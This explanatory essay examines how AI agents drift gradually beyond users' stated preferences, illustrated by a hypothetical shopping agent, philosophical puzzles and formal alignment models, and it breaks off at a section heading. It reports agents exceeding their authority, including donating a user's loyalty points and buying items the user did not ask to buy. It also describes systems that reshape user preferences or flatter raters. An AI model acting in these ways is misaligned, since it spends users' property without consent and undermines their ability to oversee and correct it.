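# Gradual drift of AI agents beyond their users' stated preferences

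## What an agent is told, what it infers and what it may do

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user over several steps. People use agents to shop, book travel, send messages, invest and run software. Gradual drift is a growing gap between what an agent does and the preferences its user has stated. It builds up over many small steps, most of which look sensible on their own. The user's preferences may also change over the months the agent acts for them, and the agent's choices may contribute to that change.

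In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of documented agent failures, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A system is more autonomous the more work it does between one point where a person takes part and the next. A chatbot that recommends headphones leaves the decision to the user after each answer. An agent with a linked card can take a request for wireless headphones under $150, then search, choose and pay before the user looks again. A Visa executive gave that example in June 2026, when Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026).

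Shopping through AI agents is still new. Meta's agent Muse has more than 10 million users, according to Financial Express's *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*, but DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents.

### Instructions, memory and permissions

The company that trained an agent's model sets general rules, the app's developer adds its own, and the user then types a request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's fixed rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a similar but less strict order for that company's models. Under both documents, the agent may use text it finds while working, such as a product page, as information but should not obey it. OpenAI also gives the assistant's own earlier messages no authority,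 so an agent that announced a purchase last month should not treat that message as an order to buy again.

A stated preference is what the user has said they want, including limits and standing instructions. An inferred preference is what the agent concludes the user wants from past choices, memory or context. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes much the same distinction between explicit and implicit preferences. It adds that agents rely heavily on inference because users supply few explicit signals, although those signals are informative.

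Memory carries both what an agent is told and what it infers from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in 2024, mostly kept what users told it to keep. The newer system in OpenAI's *Dreaming* uses a background process to build a record of the user from many past chats. That record can include an instruction about how to respond, a constraint such as being vegetarian, or something the user never framed as a preference, such as living near San Francisco and so wanting local options. The process also updates entries over time, for example by changing an upcoming trip to Singapore to a past one. Users can read a summary and correct it, but the agent still works from a paraphrase of what they said, and that paraphrase can change without any new input from them.

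Xu and colleagues put the arrangement in symbols. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ according to a policy

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, \hat{p}_u)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the outside world (the prices on the page, the user's latest message), $h_t$ is the agent's internal record, including whatever it has retrieved from memory, and $\hat{p}_u$ is its current estimate of what user $u$ prefers. The estimate comes from data about the user that the agent's own actions help produce. Xu and colleagues describe this closed loop as the way an agent adapts to a particular person. The loop can also reinforce the agent's own choices. If the agent buys a greener soap and the user says nothing, it can record both the purchase and the silence as evidence of what the user likes.

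An agent's scope of authority is the set of actions the user has allowed it to take. Software can enforce part of this scope. Visa promises spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants. ChatGPT Wallet, which reached some US subscribers in November 2026, gives the agent a payment token instead of the card number and requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). These checks may become less frequent. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and Financial Express describes plans for spending limits and product rules that would let users approve purchases in advance.

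A spending limit still leaves many choices to the agent. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The agent can still pick the airline, accept a nonrefundable fare and add insurance without asking again. OpenAI wants its models to agree with the user beforehand on which sub-goals they may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when they must stop and ask. In the company's example of a business trip to London, the assistant reads back the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 ceiling and a 24-hour deadline before it books anything. If the job turns out to require going beyond those terms, the assistant has to go back to the user, even when the extra step seems to be in the user's interest. Renewed consent means asking the user again before applying an earlier permission to a new kind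 of action.

### Why no instruction covers every case

*AcCoRD* (2026) tests how agents work with simulated users. It includes a mock store of more than a million products, where a shopper's first request can fall short in several ways. The shopper may leave a preference unmentioned, may want one option but accept another with less satisfaction, or may want something the store doesn't stock and have to settle for something else. The test also includes "triggered" preferences, which even a careful shopper can't state in advance because they concern options so particular that the shopper is unlikely to think of them until something brings them up.

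Designers can tell an agent to guess a user's unstated preferences or to ask about them. The shopping agent in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a study of when agents should interrupt people, is told to satisfy the request "including any preferences they have not told you yet", and those preferences count toward its score. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a more cautious prompt, which tells the agent to search memory, to ask when memory holds nothing relevant, and to buy nothing unless every listed feature matches. But OpenAI warns that if an agent's scope requires users to confirm trivial actions, they may learn to approve everything automatically.

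Timing adds to the difficulty. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, a 2026 analysis of posts about the agent OpenClaw, describes users configuring the agent, leaving it to run alone and checking afterward. Whether people could protect something they valued depended on when they could set the relevant condition. For four of the six groups of values in the study, they could set it before the run began, though that helps only with the conditions they think of.

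Better drafting would narrow these gaps but not close them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's rules to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs interpretation. Anthropic wants its models to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect standards the user might never mention, such as staying in the programming language they already use. This is good advice for a single request, but a standing instruction is harder because the agent reinterprets it with every order and can base each interpretation on the previous one.

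### A year with a shopping agent

In January, a hypothetical shopper gives an agent her card, access to her account at an online store, and a standing instruction to "prefer the sustainable product when the price difference is small". She doesn't say what counts as "small". She checks the first few orders and then stops.

Her usual laundry detergent costs $10.00. In January the agent buys a certified one for $10.50, which is plainly what she asked for. In April it switches to a concentrated version with less packaging for $11.20, judging the difference small because it is only seventy cents more than it has been paying. It reasons the same way when it moves to a $12.00 refill in July and a $12.90 one in October. Each step adds less than a dollar, but she now pays 29 percent more than her usual detergent costs, and no one has asked her whether she considers that a small difference.

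An agent's reference point is what it compares a new choice with, which may be the original instruction or its own latest choice. In January the agent compared prices with that of the ordinary detergent, as the user presumably intended. From April it compared them with the price of its last purchase. She never said which price to use, so no single order broke an explicit rule.

In November the agent drops the coffee brand its user has bought for years. The replacement costs the same and has the same certificate, but the old brand's parent company has a poor environmental rating. The agent's memory summary for her now includes the line "cares about sustainability", ten months of greener orders support it, and she has returned nothing. The agent could fairly guess from this that she also has a preference about companies, but her instruction was about products.

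In December the store says that her loyalty points, worth $40, will expire at the end of the month, and offers to convert them into a donation to a reforestation charity. No order is due before then, so the points would otherwise go unused. The charity fits her profile and the agent already has access to the account, so it donates the points.

A reviewer who saw only the December choice and the profile might well accept the choice. If the reviewer saw the January instruction instead of the profile, they would ask what a donation has to do with choosing between two products.

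### What moved during the year

Three things can move in a case like this: the agent's conduct, the authority it treats as granted, and the user's own preferences.

The shopper's agent changed its behavior with the detergent order and again with the coffee order. Researchers use a narrower term, goal drift, for an agent's departure from its assigned goal during a long task. Her agent could complete every order as planned, without goal drift in any one task, and still end the year acting far from the preferences she stated in January.

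In December, the agent expanded its own authority. She had allowed it to buy things, but it treated access to her account as permission to give something away. An agent's conduct can also drift while it stays within its authority, as with the detergent orders, which were all permitted purchases. If an agent stopped seeking a required approval but bought the same goods as before, it would expand its authority with no visible change in the shopping. Wang and colleagues also distinguish the two. They use "accumulated behavioral drift" for behavior that moves away from the agent's role or the user's current wishes over repeated interaction, and "overextension of delegated authority" for permissions for one purpose that spread into broader activities.

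It is much harder to tell whether her preferences changed. A preference change is a change in what the user wants, whether or not the agent caused it. Perhaps she read about deforestation in the spring and now cares more about it. Perhaps months of refills have made $12.90 seem like the normal price of detergent. Or she may want what she wanted in January and not have looked at a receipt since. She keeps the detergent in all three cases, so the order history is identical.

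### Overreach, misunderstanding and a change of mind

An overreach is a single action outside the scope of authority. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a user asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. Drift can end in an overreach, as it did with the donation of the points. A reviewer can identify an overreach by checking one action against a list of permissions, but can find the detergent problem only by comparing the orders.

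An agent that misunderstands a request at the start departs from what the user wants right away. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Had the shopper's agent taken "small" to mean anything up to 30 percent, it could have bought a $12.90 detergent in the first week, while she was still checking. A clarifying question in January would have settled what "small" meant and might also have prevented the later price rises, but few people would have thought to ask about loyalty points then. Some real cases are hard to classify. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes an agent that secured a $30,000 speaking slot at Davos for a founder who could not afford it, which could be an overreach or a misread request.

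Legitimate adaptation can look much like drift from outside, because in both cases the agent departs from the original instruction. People change their minds, and an agent that always held them to their first instructions would serve them badly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, cite evidence that the preferences people state at the start of a session often diverge from their later behavior. They recommend that agents follow what users do rather than rely on what they first said, and that memory store users' goals and values as well as their past actions. They also recommend that users be able to override or adjust the agent's initiative at any point.

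If the shopper writes in June that she would happily pay a third more for refills, the October order follows her wishes, and under OpenAI's rules her later instruction replaces the earlier one. Problems arise when she has never stated the change. OpenAI lets context shift some defaults, such as tone, but wants others, such as truthfulness, to change only on explicit instruction, so that the shift stays visible. Spending someone's money or giving away their property seems to call for explicit instruction too. The company's rule that an agent may not widen its own scope without approval also supports this.

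### Two comparisons

Detecting drift requires comparing the agent's conduct with both the original instruction and what the user says now when fully informed.

To be "fully informed," the shopper would need to see what the agent bought, what the ordinary product cost at the time, which choices the agent made without her, and what she can still undo. If someone asks only whether she likes her detergent, she may say yes without knowing about the extra $2.90. Records from Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the subject of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), can help by showing what information each party to a disputed transaction had. But PYMNTS notes that there is often no record of what the shopper allowed and what the agent decided alone.

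If she looks at the December statement and says she would have spent the points, the agent's handling of them fails both comparisons. The coffee switch may fail only one. If she hears the reason for it and says she would have done the same, the agent went beyond her instruction, but she approves. Her approval matters a good deal, though the agent did not have it when it placed the order.

The comparisons can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the agent had stayed within 5 percent of the ordinary price all year, but the shopper lost her job in August and would now object to paying anything extra. The agent would not have drifted, because its conduct would still match her instruction, but it would have failed to find out that her preferences had changed.

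The original instruction does not change, so anyone can check the agent's conduct against it later, though it does go out of date. The informed answer is current, but the user gives it after a year of living with the agent's choices. If she looks at the full list in December and says that 29 percent is fine, the agent can rely on her answer for the next order. Her answer does not show whether she changed her mind or just got used to the price.

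## Why small reasonable steps can add up to a large departure

An agent's conduct can drift a long way even if the shopper wants exactly the same things in December as she did in January, though changes in her preferences would complicate matters. How far it drifts depends largely on what the agent compares each new choice with.

### Measuring from the instruction or from the last purchase

Replace her word "small" with a precise limit, so that a greener product may cost up to 5 percent more. Let $p_0$ be the price of the ordinary detergent and $p_n$ the price of the agent's $n$-th order. If the agent's reference point is the original instruction, it compares every order with the ordinary product:

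$$p_n \le 1.05\,p_0$$

A $10.00 detergent then never costs her more than $10.50, however many orders the agent places. If the reference point is the agent's latest choice, the limit applies to each step instead:

$$p_n \le 1.05\,p_{n-1} \quad\text{which allows}\quad p_n \le 1.05^n\,p_0$$

Twelve increases of 5 percent multiply the price by $1.05^{12}$, or about 1.80. She pays $17.96, 80 percent more than the original price, although all twelve orders passed a 5 percent test.

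This illustration makes the strong assumptions that the agent uses its full allowance each time, always moves upward, and always finds something greener at exactly the right price. A real store would probably run out of greener detergents first. But the agent in her example year reached a 29 percent premium in only four steps, of 5.0, 6.7, 7.1 and 7.5 percent, as the increase it counted as "small" grew along with the price.

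Measuring from the original instruction means always comparing against the same product, but at its current price rather than its January price. If the ordinary detergent goes up to $11.00, the limit goes up to $11.55.

Now suppose the agent still measures from its last purchase, but each order is equally likely to cost 5 percent more or 5 percent less than the one before, and each change is independent of the others. Many of the errors cancel. The variances of independent errors add, so the typical gap after $n$ orders (the standard deviation) is roughly $5\% \times \sqrt{n}$, or 17 percent after twelve. An agent that errs upward three times out of four typically drifts much further, because its downward errors cancel only some of its upward ones.

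| Orders | Measured from the ordinary product: largest gap | Measured from the last purchase, no leaning: typical gap | Upward three times in four: expected gap | Always upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 22% |
| 12 | 5% | 17% | 34% | 80% |
| 48 | 5% | 35% | 227% | 940% |

A shopping agent's errors are probably biased in one direction. The shopper told it to favor greener products, and if those tend to cost more, the agent will usually choose the more expensive product when it is unsure. Its errors may also influence one another, since an agent can use its earlier orders as examples.

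### Approving every step

An agent can get more than the price wrong. Suppose it makes 20 judgment calls over the year, and the shopper, if asked, would endorse each one with probability 0.95. If the calls are independent, the chance that she would endorse all of them is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. For that chance to reach 0.95, the probability for each call would have to be about 0.997.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that her judgments of the agent's calls are independent. If she would instead accept or reject the agent's taste wholesale, the chance that she endorses every call could be as high as 0.95. Real judgments probably fall somewhere between these two cases. In both, she would reject one call in twenty on average, but in the wholesale case the rejections would come all at once.

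She might also endorse all twenty calls and still dislike what they add up to. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) makes this point about permissions. Oversight tools usually have users confirm individual operations, but the harm builds up in the combined outcome, so a log of forty-seven approvals may not show where they were leading.

### The self-torturer

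Philosophers have argued for decades about a simpler version of this problem. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out different settings, and then he either leaves the dial where it was or permanently moves it up by one for $10,000. He can't feel any difference between neighboring settings, so every week it seems sensible to take the money. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0.

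The self-torturer prefers each setting to the one before it, but he prefers the first to the last. Such preferences are intransitive, meaning they run in a circle, and the standard theory of rational choice rules them out. Yet his preferences seem quite ordinary. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* compares him to people who like to eat but also care about how they look.

Voorhoeve and Binmore's *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* defends the standard theory. If setting 0 is painless and every setting feels exactly like the one before, then setting 1,000 must be painless too, but in the story it is painful. So at least one step must make a difference, even if it only changes how often the wearer would report discomfort. In their example, moving from setting 10 to setting 11 raises the chance of slight discomfort at any moment from 18 to 19 percent, and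 the wearer should ask whether $10,000 is worth that increase.

People can also go wrong when each step makes things slightly worse, because they often simplify a choice by ignoring any respect in which the options are nearly alike and deciding on the rest. For example, suppose three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. An employer ignores one-point differences and, when no scores are close, picks the more intelligent applicant. The employer then prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

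The shopper's instruction has this structure. The price difference between one refill and the next is small, so the agent ignores price and picks the greener product. But the difference between the $12.90 refill and the $10.00 ordinary detergent is probably not small, so the agent should buy the ordinary one. An agent that applies the instruction correctly, one pair at a time, can therefore end up with a product that the same instruction rules out when compared with the ordinary detergent.

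If the values of the steps add up, at least one step must have been a mistake. Four changes that together were not worth $2.90 to her can't each have been worth what they cost. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that there is always a single step to blame. Their example is a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The trade-off is identical every time, so there is no tipping point. On their view, avoiding a life of pain is a vague project, like writing a book. No particular afternoon of work is necessary for finishing a book, but someone who takes every afternoon off has acted irrationally overall. Because the self-torturer has such a project, he may rationally stop somewhere, even when one more step looks better.

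White (2015) objects in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that this leaves open when the self-torturer may use the permission. Someone writing an article near a leaking nuclear plant is also pursuing a vague project, but should obviously leave.

Quinn's own solution was to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and stick to it. That is good practical advice, but White points out that a man who went all the way to 1,000 without ever making a plan would still have gone wrong somewhere, even though he broke no plan. White proposes that the man act as if he had made one, taking a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset. His mistake was to judge each setting against the "shifting baseline" of the one before. To find a stopping point, White borrows the philosopher Erik Carlson's method of comparing only settings that are far enough apart to distinguish,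 such as every fiftieth one, and stopping at the highest that is better than all the earlier ones.

This is close to using the original instruction as the reference point. The shopper made no plan for her detergent, but she would hardly have agreed in January to one that ended at $17.96. Carlson's wider spacing also suggests reviewing an agent by comparing December's order with January's rather than with October's. White's rule stops applying when something relevant changes in a way the person couldn't have foreseen, so an agent could still adapt if, say, the store stopped selling the ordinary detergent.

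The shopper's case differs from the self-torturer's in two ways. Her detergent problem is much milder because she can go back to the ordinary detergent next week, while he can never turn the dial down. Her donated loyalty points are closer to his case, since she can't get them back. The self-torturer also makes every choice himself, with full information, whereas she saw only the first few orders.

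### How small is "small"?

Her instruction also raises a much older puzzle, the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but anyone who keeps applying that principle must eventually call five grains a heap. Likewise, if 50 cents is a small difference, 51 cents surely is too, and repeating that reasoning one cent at a time leads to calling $8 a small difference.

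Elson notes in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that philosophers widely regard such principles as compelling but false. They disagree about whether the exact boundary is indeterminate or just unknowable. Elson thinks the self-torturer faces a practical version of the paradox, in which he can't answer "borderline" because he has to act. If so, the puzzle gives no special reason to abandon the standard theory.

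In one of Elson's examples, a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. No single stone seems to make the difference between a cairn and a mere pile, so the shepherd never seems to have a reason to start. The difficulty disappears with exact numbers. If a cairn takes 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour and there are ten hours of daylight, the shepherd can relax for two and a half hours and then has to start work.

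An exact number would also make the shopper's limit less vague, but a strict limit of 5 percent still allows an 80 percent premium over repeated purchases if the agent measures each increase from its last purchase. A vague limit measured from the ordinary product would probably stop the agent much earlier, because few people would call $7.96 a small difference on a $10.00 item. If the shopper could fix only the vagueness or the reference point, she should fix the reference point.

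### Why people agree again

An agent could also ask the shopper before each step. Whether that would protect them depends on how people respond to a series of growing requests.

In a classic 1966 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser phoned women in California and asked them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later, they asked these women, and others they had not called before, to let a team of five or six men spend two hours in the house listing its household products. About 53 percent of the women who had answered the questions agreed to this much bigger request, compared with 22 percent of the others. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree once may start to see themselves as the kind of person who agrees to such things.

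Later results are much weaker. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, tend to find small effects, and nobody has reproduced one as large as the original. The technique also failed in some early studies, such as Fish and Kaplan's *Does a “Foot-in-the-Door” Get You in or out?* (1974), which found no increase in compliance among 151 people. When the first request took little effort, as tapping "approve" on a phone does, agreeing to it made people less likely to agree later.

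The foot-in-the-door effect is weak evidence that a user who approves one extension will approve the next, because the experiments on it involved only a couple of requests from people. They did not test a year of requests from software the user had chosen.

Voorhoeve and Binmore's account of ignoring small differences seems a better fit, because it needs no change in how the user sees herself. If the agent asks in October whether it may spend 90 cents more than last time, the user is in the self-torturer's position and may well say yes. If it asks whether she wants to pay $12.90 for something whose ordinary version costs $10.00, she can judge the whole departure. Asking for her consent again protects her much better when the question includes the original comparison.

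### The case for letting agents extend instructions

An agent that never went beyond its instructions would be of little use. When shopping, for example, it would have to stop at the first item that was out of stock. Huang draws a demanding test from Google DeepMind's work on delegation, under which the user has granted a license rather than defined a task if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome. By that standard, Huang notes, most open-ended use of agents is closer to licensing. People who want help with the shopping are unlikely to write formal specifications.

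But extending an instruction is different from building one extension on another. An agent can apply January's instruction to coffee, paper towels and a new store, starting each time from what the shopper said. It may misjudge all three, but a mistake about coffee won't carry over to the paper towels. The agent went wrong with the coffee and the loyalty points because it relied on its own earlier orders to justify a new kind of choice.

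Some users would happily pay 30 percent more for refills, but an agent that goes back to the original instruction and stays within 5 percent will never discover this unless it asks. A user who wants a trustee with its own judgment may find the questions annoying. For detergent, asking briefly interrupts the user, while not asking costs a few dollars. For the loyalty points, one question in December would have been enough.

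### When to delegate to an imperfect agent

An agent is aligned when its goals match those of the person it serves. Nobody can expect a perfect match. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost.

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, turn "enough" into a calculation. They begin with universal delegation, in which a user is willing to hand over any decision at all. For every set of options $A$ and every option $a$ in it, she must expect to do at least as well by leaving the choice to the agent:

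$$E_\pi[u(B(A))] \ge E_\pi[u(a)]$$

Here $\pi$ stands for her beliefs, $u$ for how much she values each outcome, and $B(A)$ for the option the agent would pick. Under some technical conditions, this provably requires near-perfect alignment. If she learned exactly what the agent believes and values, and then preferred one option to another, the agent would have to prefer it too.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. The user can weigh the agent's alignment against its accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (which options it has). In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would always open it herself. Bob knows one value that is not in the box, but he values opening it either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal chances.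 If Bob shared her values, letting him decide would be worth about 2.33 to her. With his actual values, it is worth about 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she gets by deciding herself, so she should keep the decision. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a score that weighs gains from correct decisions against losses from errors.

Access to better options can make delegating worthwhile. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to those three and two better ones. A box is worth 0.67 on average when she chooses and 1.90 when he does. Even if Bob charged a fee that Alice would rather not pay, she would still gain by delegating as long as the fee was smaller than the difference.

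This supports the shopper's decision in January. The agent can search far more products than she can, so she might reasonably accept it spending a little more than she would. But she was considering an agent that chose between similar products, and drift changes which decisions the agent makes. By December they included what to do with her loyalty points, and the agent's reach now included an option, giving away $40, that may have been worse than anything it could do with a detergent order. Herrmann and colleagues warn that reach can make delegation worse for this reason. Each new kind of decision made under an old permission also brings her closer to universal delegation, for which an agent aligned enough to buy detergent may not be aligned enough.

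### Deciding again every month

An extended version, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), sketches what happens when the user faces the choice repeatedly. It treats this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the user either decides for herself or delegates, then uses the result to guide her next choice. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm moved toward the best policy, and did so reliably when payoffs didn't vary much. Trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because a single bad round may do too much harm. The paper leaves a fuller treatment of sequential decisions to future work.

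The bandit model assumes that the user sees the payoff of every round and that delegating has the same average payoff throughout. The shopper stopped checking after the first few orders, so she learned almost nothing from the rest. If the agent's conduct is drifting, its past record also makes it look better than it now is. A year of good detergent orders is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle her points.

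A user who monitors her agent carefully may still fail to correct its drift if she asks only whether the agent is worth keeping. Suppose it saves her time that she values at $10 a month, but its drifting choices waste 50 cents in the first month and 50 cents more each month after that. In the nineteenth month it wastes $9.50, yet she is still better off keeping it than dropping it. But she could also keep the agent and return it to the instruction she gave it in January, which would restore nearly all of the $10.

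## When the user's preferences change as well

If the shopper comes to want what the agent buys, the gap between her wishes and its orders can close without the agent correcting anything.

Suppose an agent plans a user's dinners for two periods. She values a period of cooking at 6 and a period of takeaway at 4, but after one period of takeaway she values takeaway at 9 and cooking still at 6. If the agent scores each period by the preferences she holds at the time, takeaway gives 4 + 9 = 13 and cooking gives 6 + 6 = 12, so it should switch her to takeaway. If it scores both periods by the preferences she started with, takeaway gives 4 + 4 = 8 and cooking still gives 12, so it should leave her cooking. Both calculations are correct, and knowing more about her dinners would not help the agent choose between them.

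### A model of a user who can change

Engineers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the system picks an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores the step. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. The reward function is fixed, which amounts to assuming that the user's preferences never change.

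Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world, $A$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of "cognitive states" the user can be in. Each cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and moods, and has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the agent's action. Because the action $a_t$ affects both, ordering takeaway can put food on the table and also change what the user will want next time.

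Carroll and colleagues decide whether an agent has influenced someone by comparing how her preferences develop with how they would have developed if the agent had done nothing. Any difference counts as influence, whether it comes from a good cooking lesson or a misleading advertisement.

They call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to have. The dinner example is ambiguous because the best plan is to cook twice under her original preferences, for a total reward of 12, but to order twice under her changed preferences, for a total of 18. An agent that could predict the change perfectly would still need someone to tell it which total to maximize.

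How we judge an agent's influence also depends on what the numbers represent. If we swap the two meals, the user starts out preferring takeaway and comes to love cooking after one period of it. The mathematics is identical, but an agent that gets her to cook now looks like a good influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude from cases like this that it may sometimes be impossible to determine the right way to score an agent from the model alone.

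### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with a different answer to the scoring question. The table applies them to the dinner example, on the assumption that without the agent the user would cook and keep her original tastes, and that the change in her tastes is permanent.

| Notion | What counts | Takeaway twice against cooking twice |
|---|---|---|
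| Real-time reward | Each period, by the preferences she has then | 13 to 12: takeaway |
| Final reward | Both periods, by the preferences she ends with | 18 to 12: takeaway |
| Initial reward | Both periods, by the preferences she starts with | 8 to 12: cooking |
| Natural shifts reward | Each period, by the preferences she would have had without the agent | 8 to 12: cooking |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for plans that leave her preferences as they would have been | Takeaway ruled out: cooking |
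| Myopic reward | The current period only, by current preferences | 4 to 6, then the same again: cooking |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Only plans that every version of her rates at least as highly as having no agent | Takeaway ruled out: cooking |

Real-time reward can favor changing the user, because later gains can outweigh an early loss, even though it sounds fair to let the person living through each moment judge it. Over one period, letting her cook beats takeaway by 6 points to 4. Over two periods takeaway wins by one point, and over ten it wins by 85 to 60. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible, predictable change. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, an agent that plans far enough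 ahead will always favor changing the user. In their example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first step at −100 and each later one at +100, so influencing him yields a net gain from the third step on. Recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective.

Final reward is more permissive still, because her earlier objections don't count. An agent scored on a year-end satisfaction survey would be judged this way. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate answers after reading them. A model can raise those ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

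Stopping the agent from planning ahead does not reliably prevent it from changing the user's preferences. A myopic agent gets the dinner example right only because takeaway starts out worse. If the first takeaway were worth 7, the agent would order it at once and change her preferences without aiming to. A myopic agent can also miss later harms. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but loses trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead can take that loss into account.

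Scoring everything by the user's initial preferences removes the reward for making the user easier to please, but it can trap them. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when he starts using the system, it will keep him believing in them and pull him back if he loses interest. This approach can also lead someone away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that optimizes for this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, which he later rates at −10 per step. Natural shifts reward also fails here, because he would have kept the ambition if left alone. Privileged reward fails too if the designer favors the ambition.

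The two most cautious notions tend to leave the agent with nothing to do. Constrained real-time reward forbids all influence, and in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy it then recommends is inaction. ParetoUD, which they propose themselves, allows influence if nobody loses by it. For every cognitive state $\theta$ the user could reach, a policy $\pi$ has to satisfy

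$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total as judged from $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that it cannot improve for one version of the user without making it worse for another. A tutor could pass if the student welcomed its influence both before and after. In the dinner example, the original user rates even one takeaway below cooking and so vetoes it, although her later self would give two takeaways 18.

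These toy examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the agent knows all the reward functions and how each action changes them. A real agent would know much less, which makes the problem harder. The inaction baseline is also hard to determine. After a year of delegated shopping, nobody can say with much confidence what the shopper would have wanted if she had never used the agent.

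More recently, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposed treating alignment as control over how preferences develop. AI systems could influence preferences within bounds, provided that people endorse the result on reflection. The bounds would have to cover the total change as well as each step, because small changes add up, just as a 5 percent limit on each price rise allowed an 80 percent premium. Kanwal and Tran also separate preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. A user's taste for takeaway could then change a great deal while her wish to eat with her family stayed the same. However, asking people what they endorse can shape their answer. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, describing the measurement of a preference as one of the ways people form it.

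### The earlier self and the present self

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

Alice foresaw this request and made a rule for it, which is a reason for the agent to follow the rule. The rule would be useless if the agent dropped it the first time she was hungry. But she may have learned something since making it, perhaps that her doctor was wrong about her diet, and an agent that held her to the old rule would be enforcing a mistake.

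The agent has reason to follow Alice's present preferences, because she is the one who will eat the dinner and a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one. But the agent may have helped to shape those preferences. In the dinner example, she prefers takeaway in the second period only because the agent ordered it in the first. If her present preference automatically determines what the agent should do, the agent can get her permission by changing what she wants.

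*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of shifting moral judgments, suggests looking at the cause of a change before deciding whether to follow it. A designer might ignore a shift if people have stopped considering all the information given, but should follow it if their later answers are better thought out. That seems right, but an agent usually sees only the choices and has to guess the cause.

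### A principal with several selves

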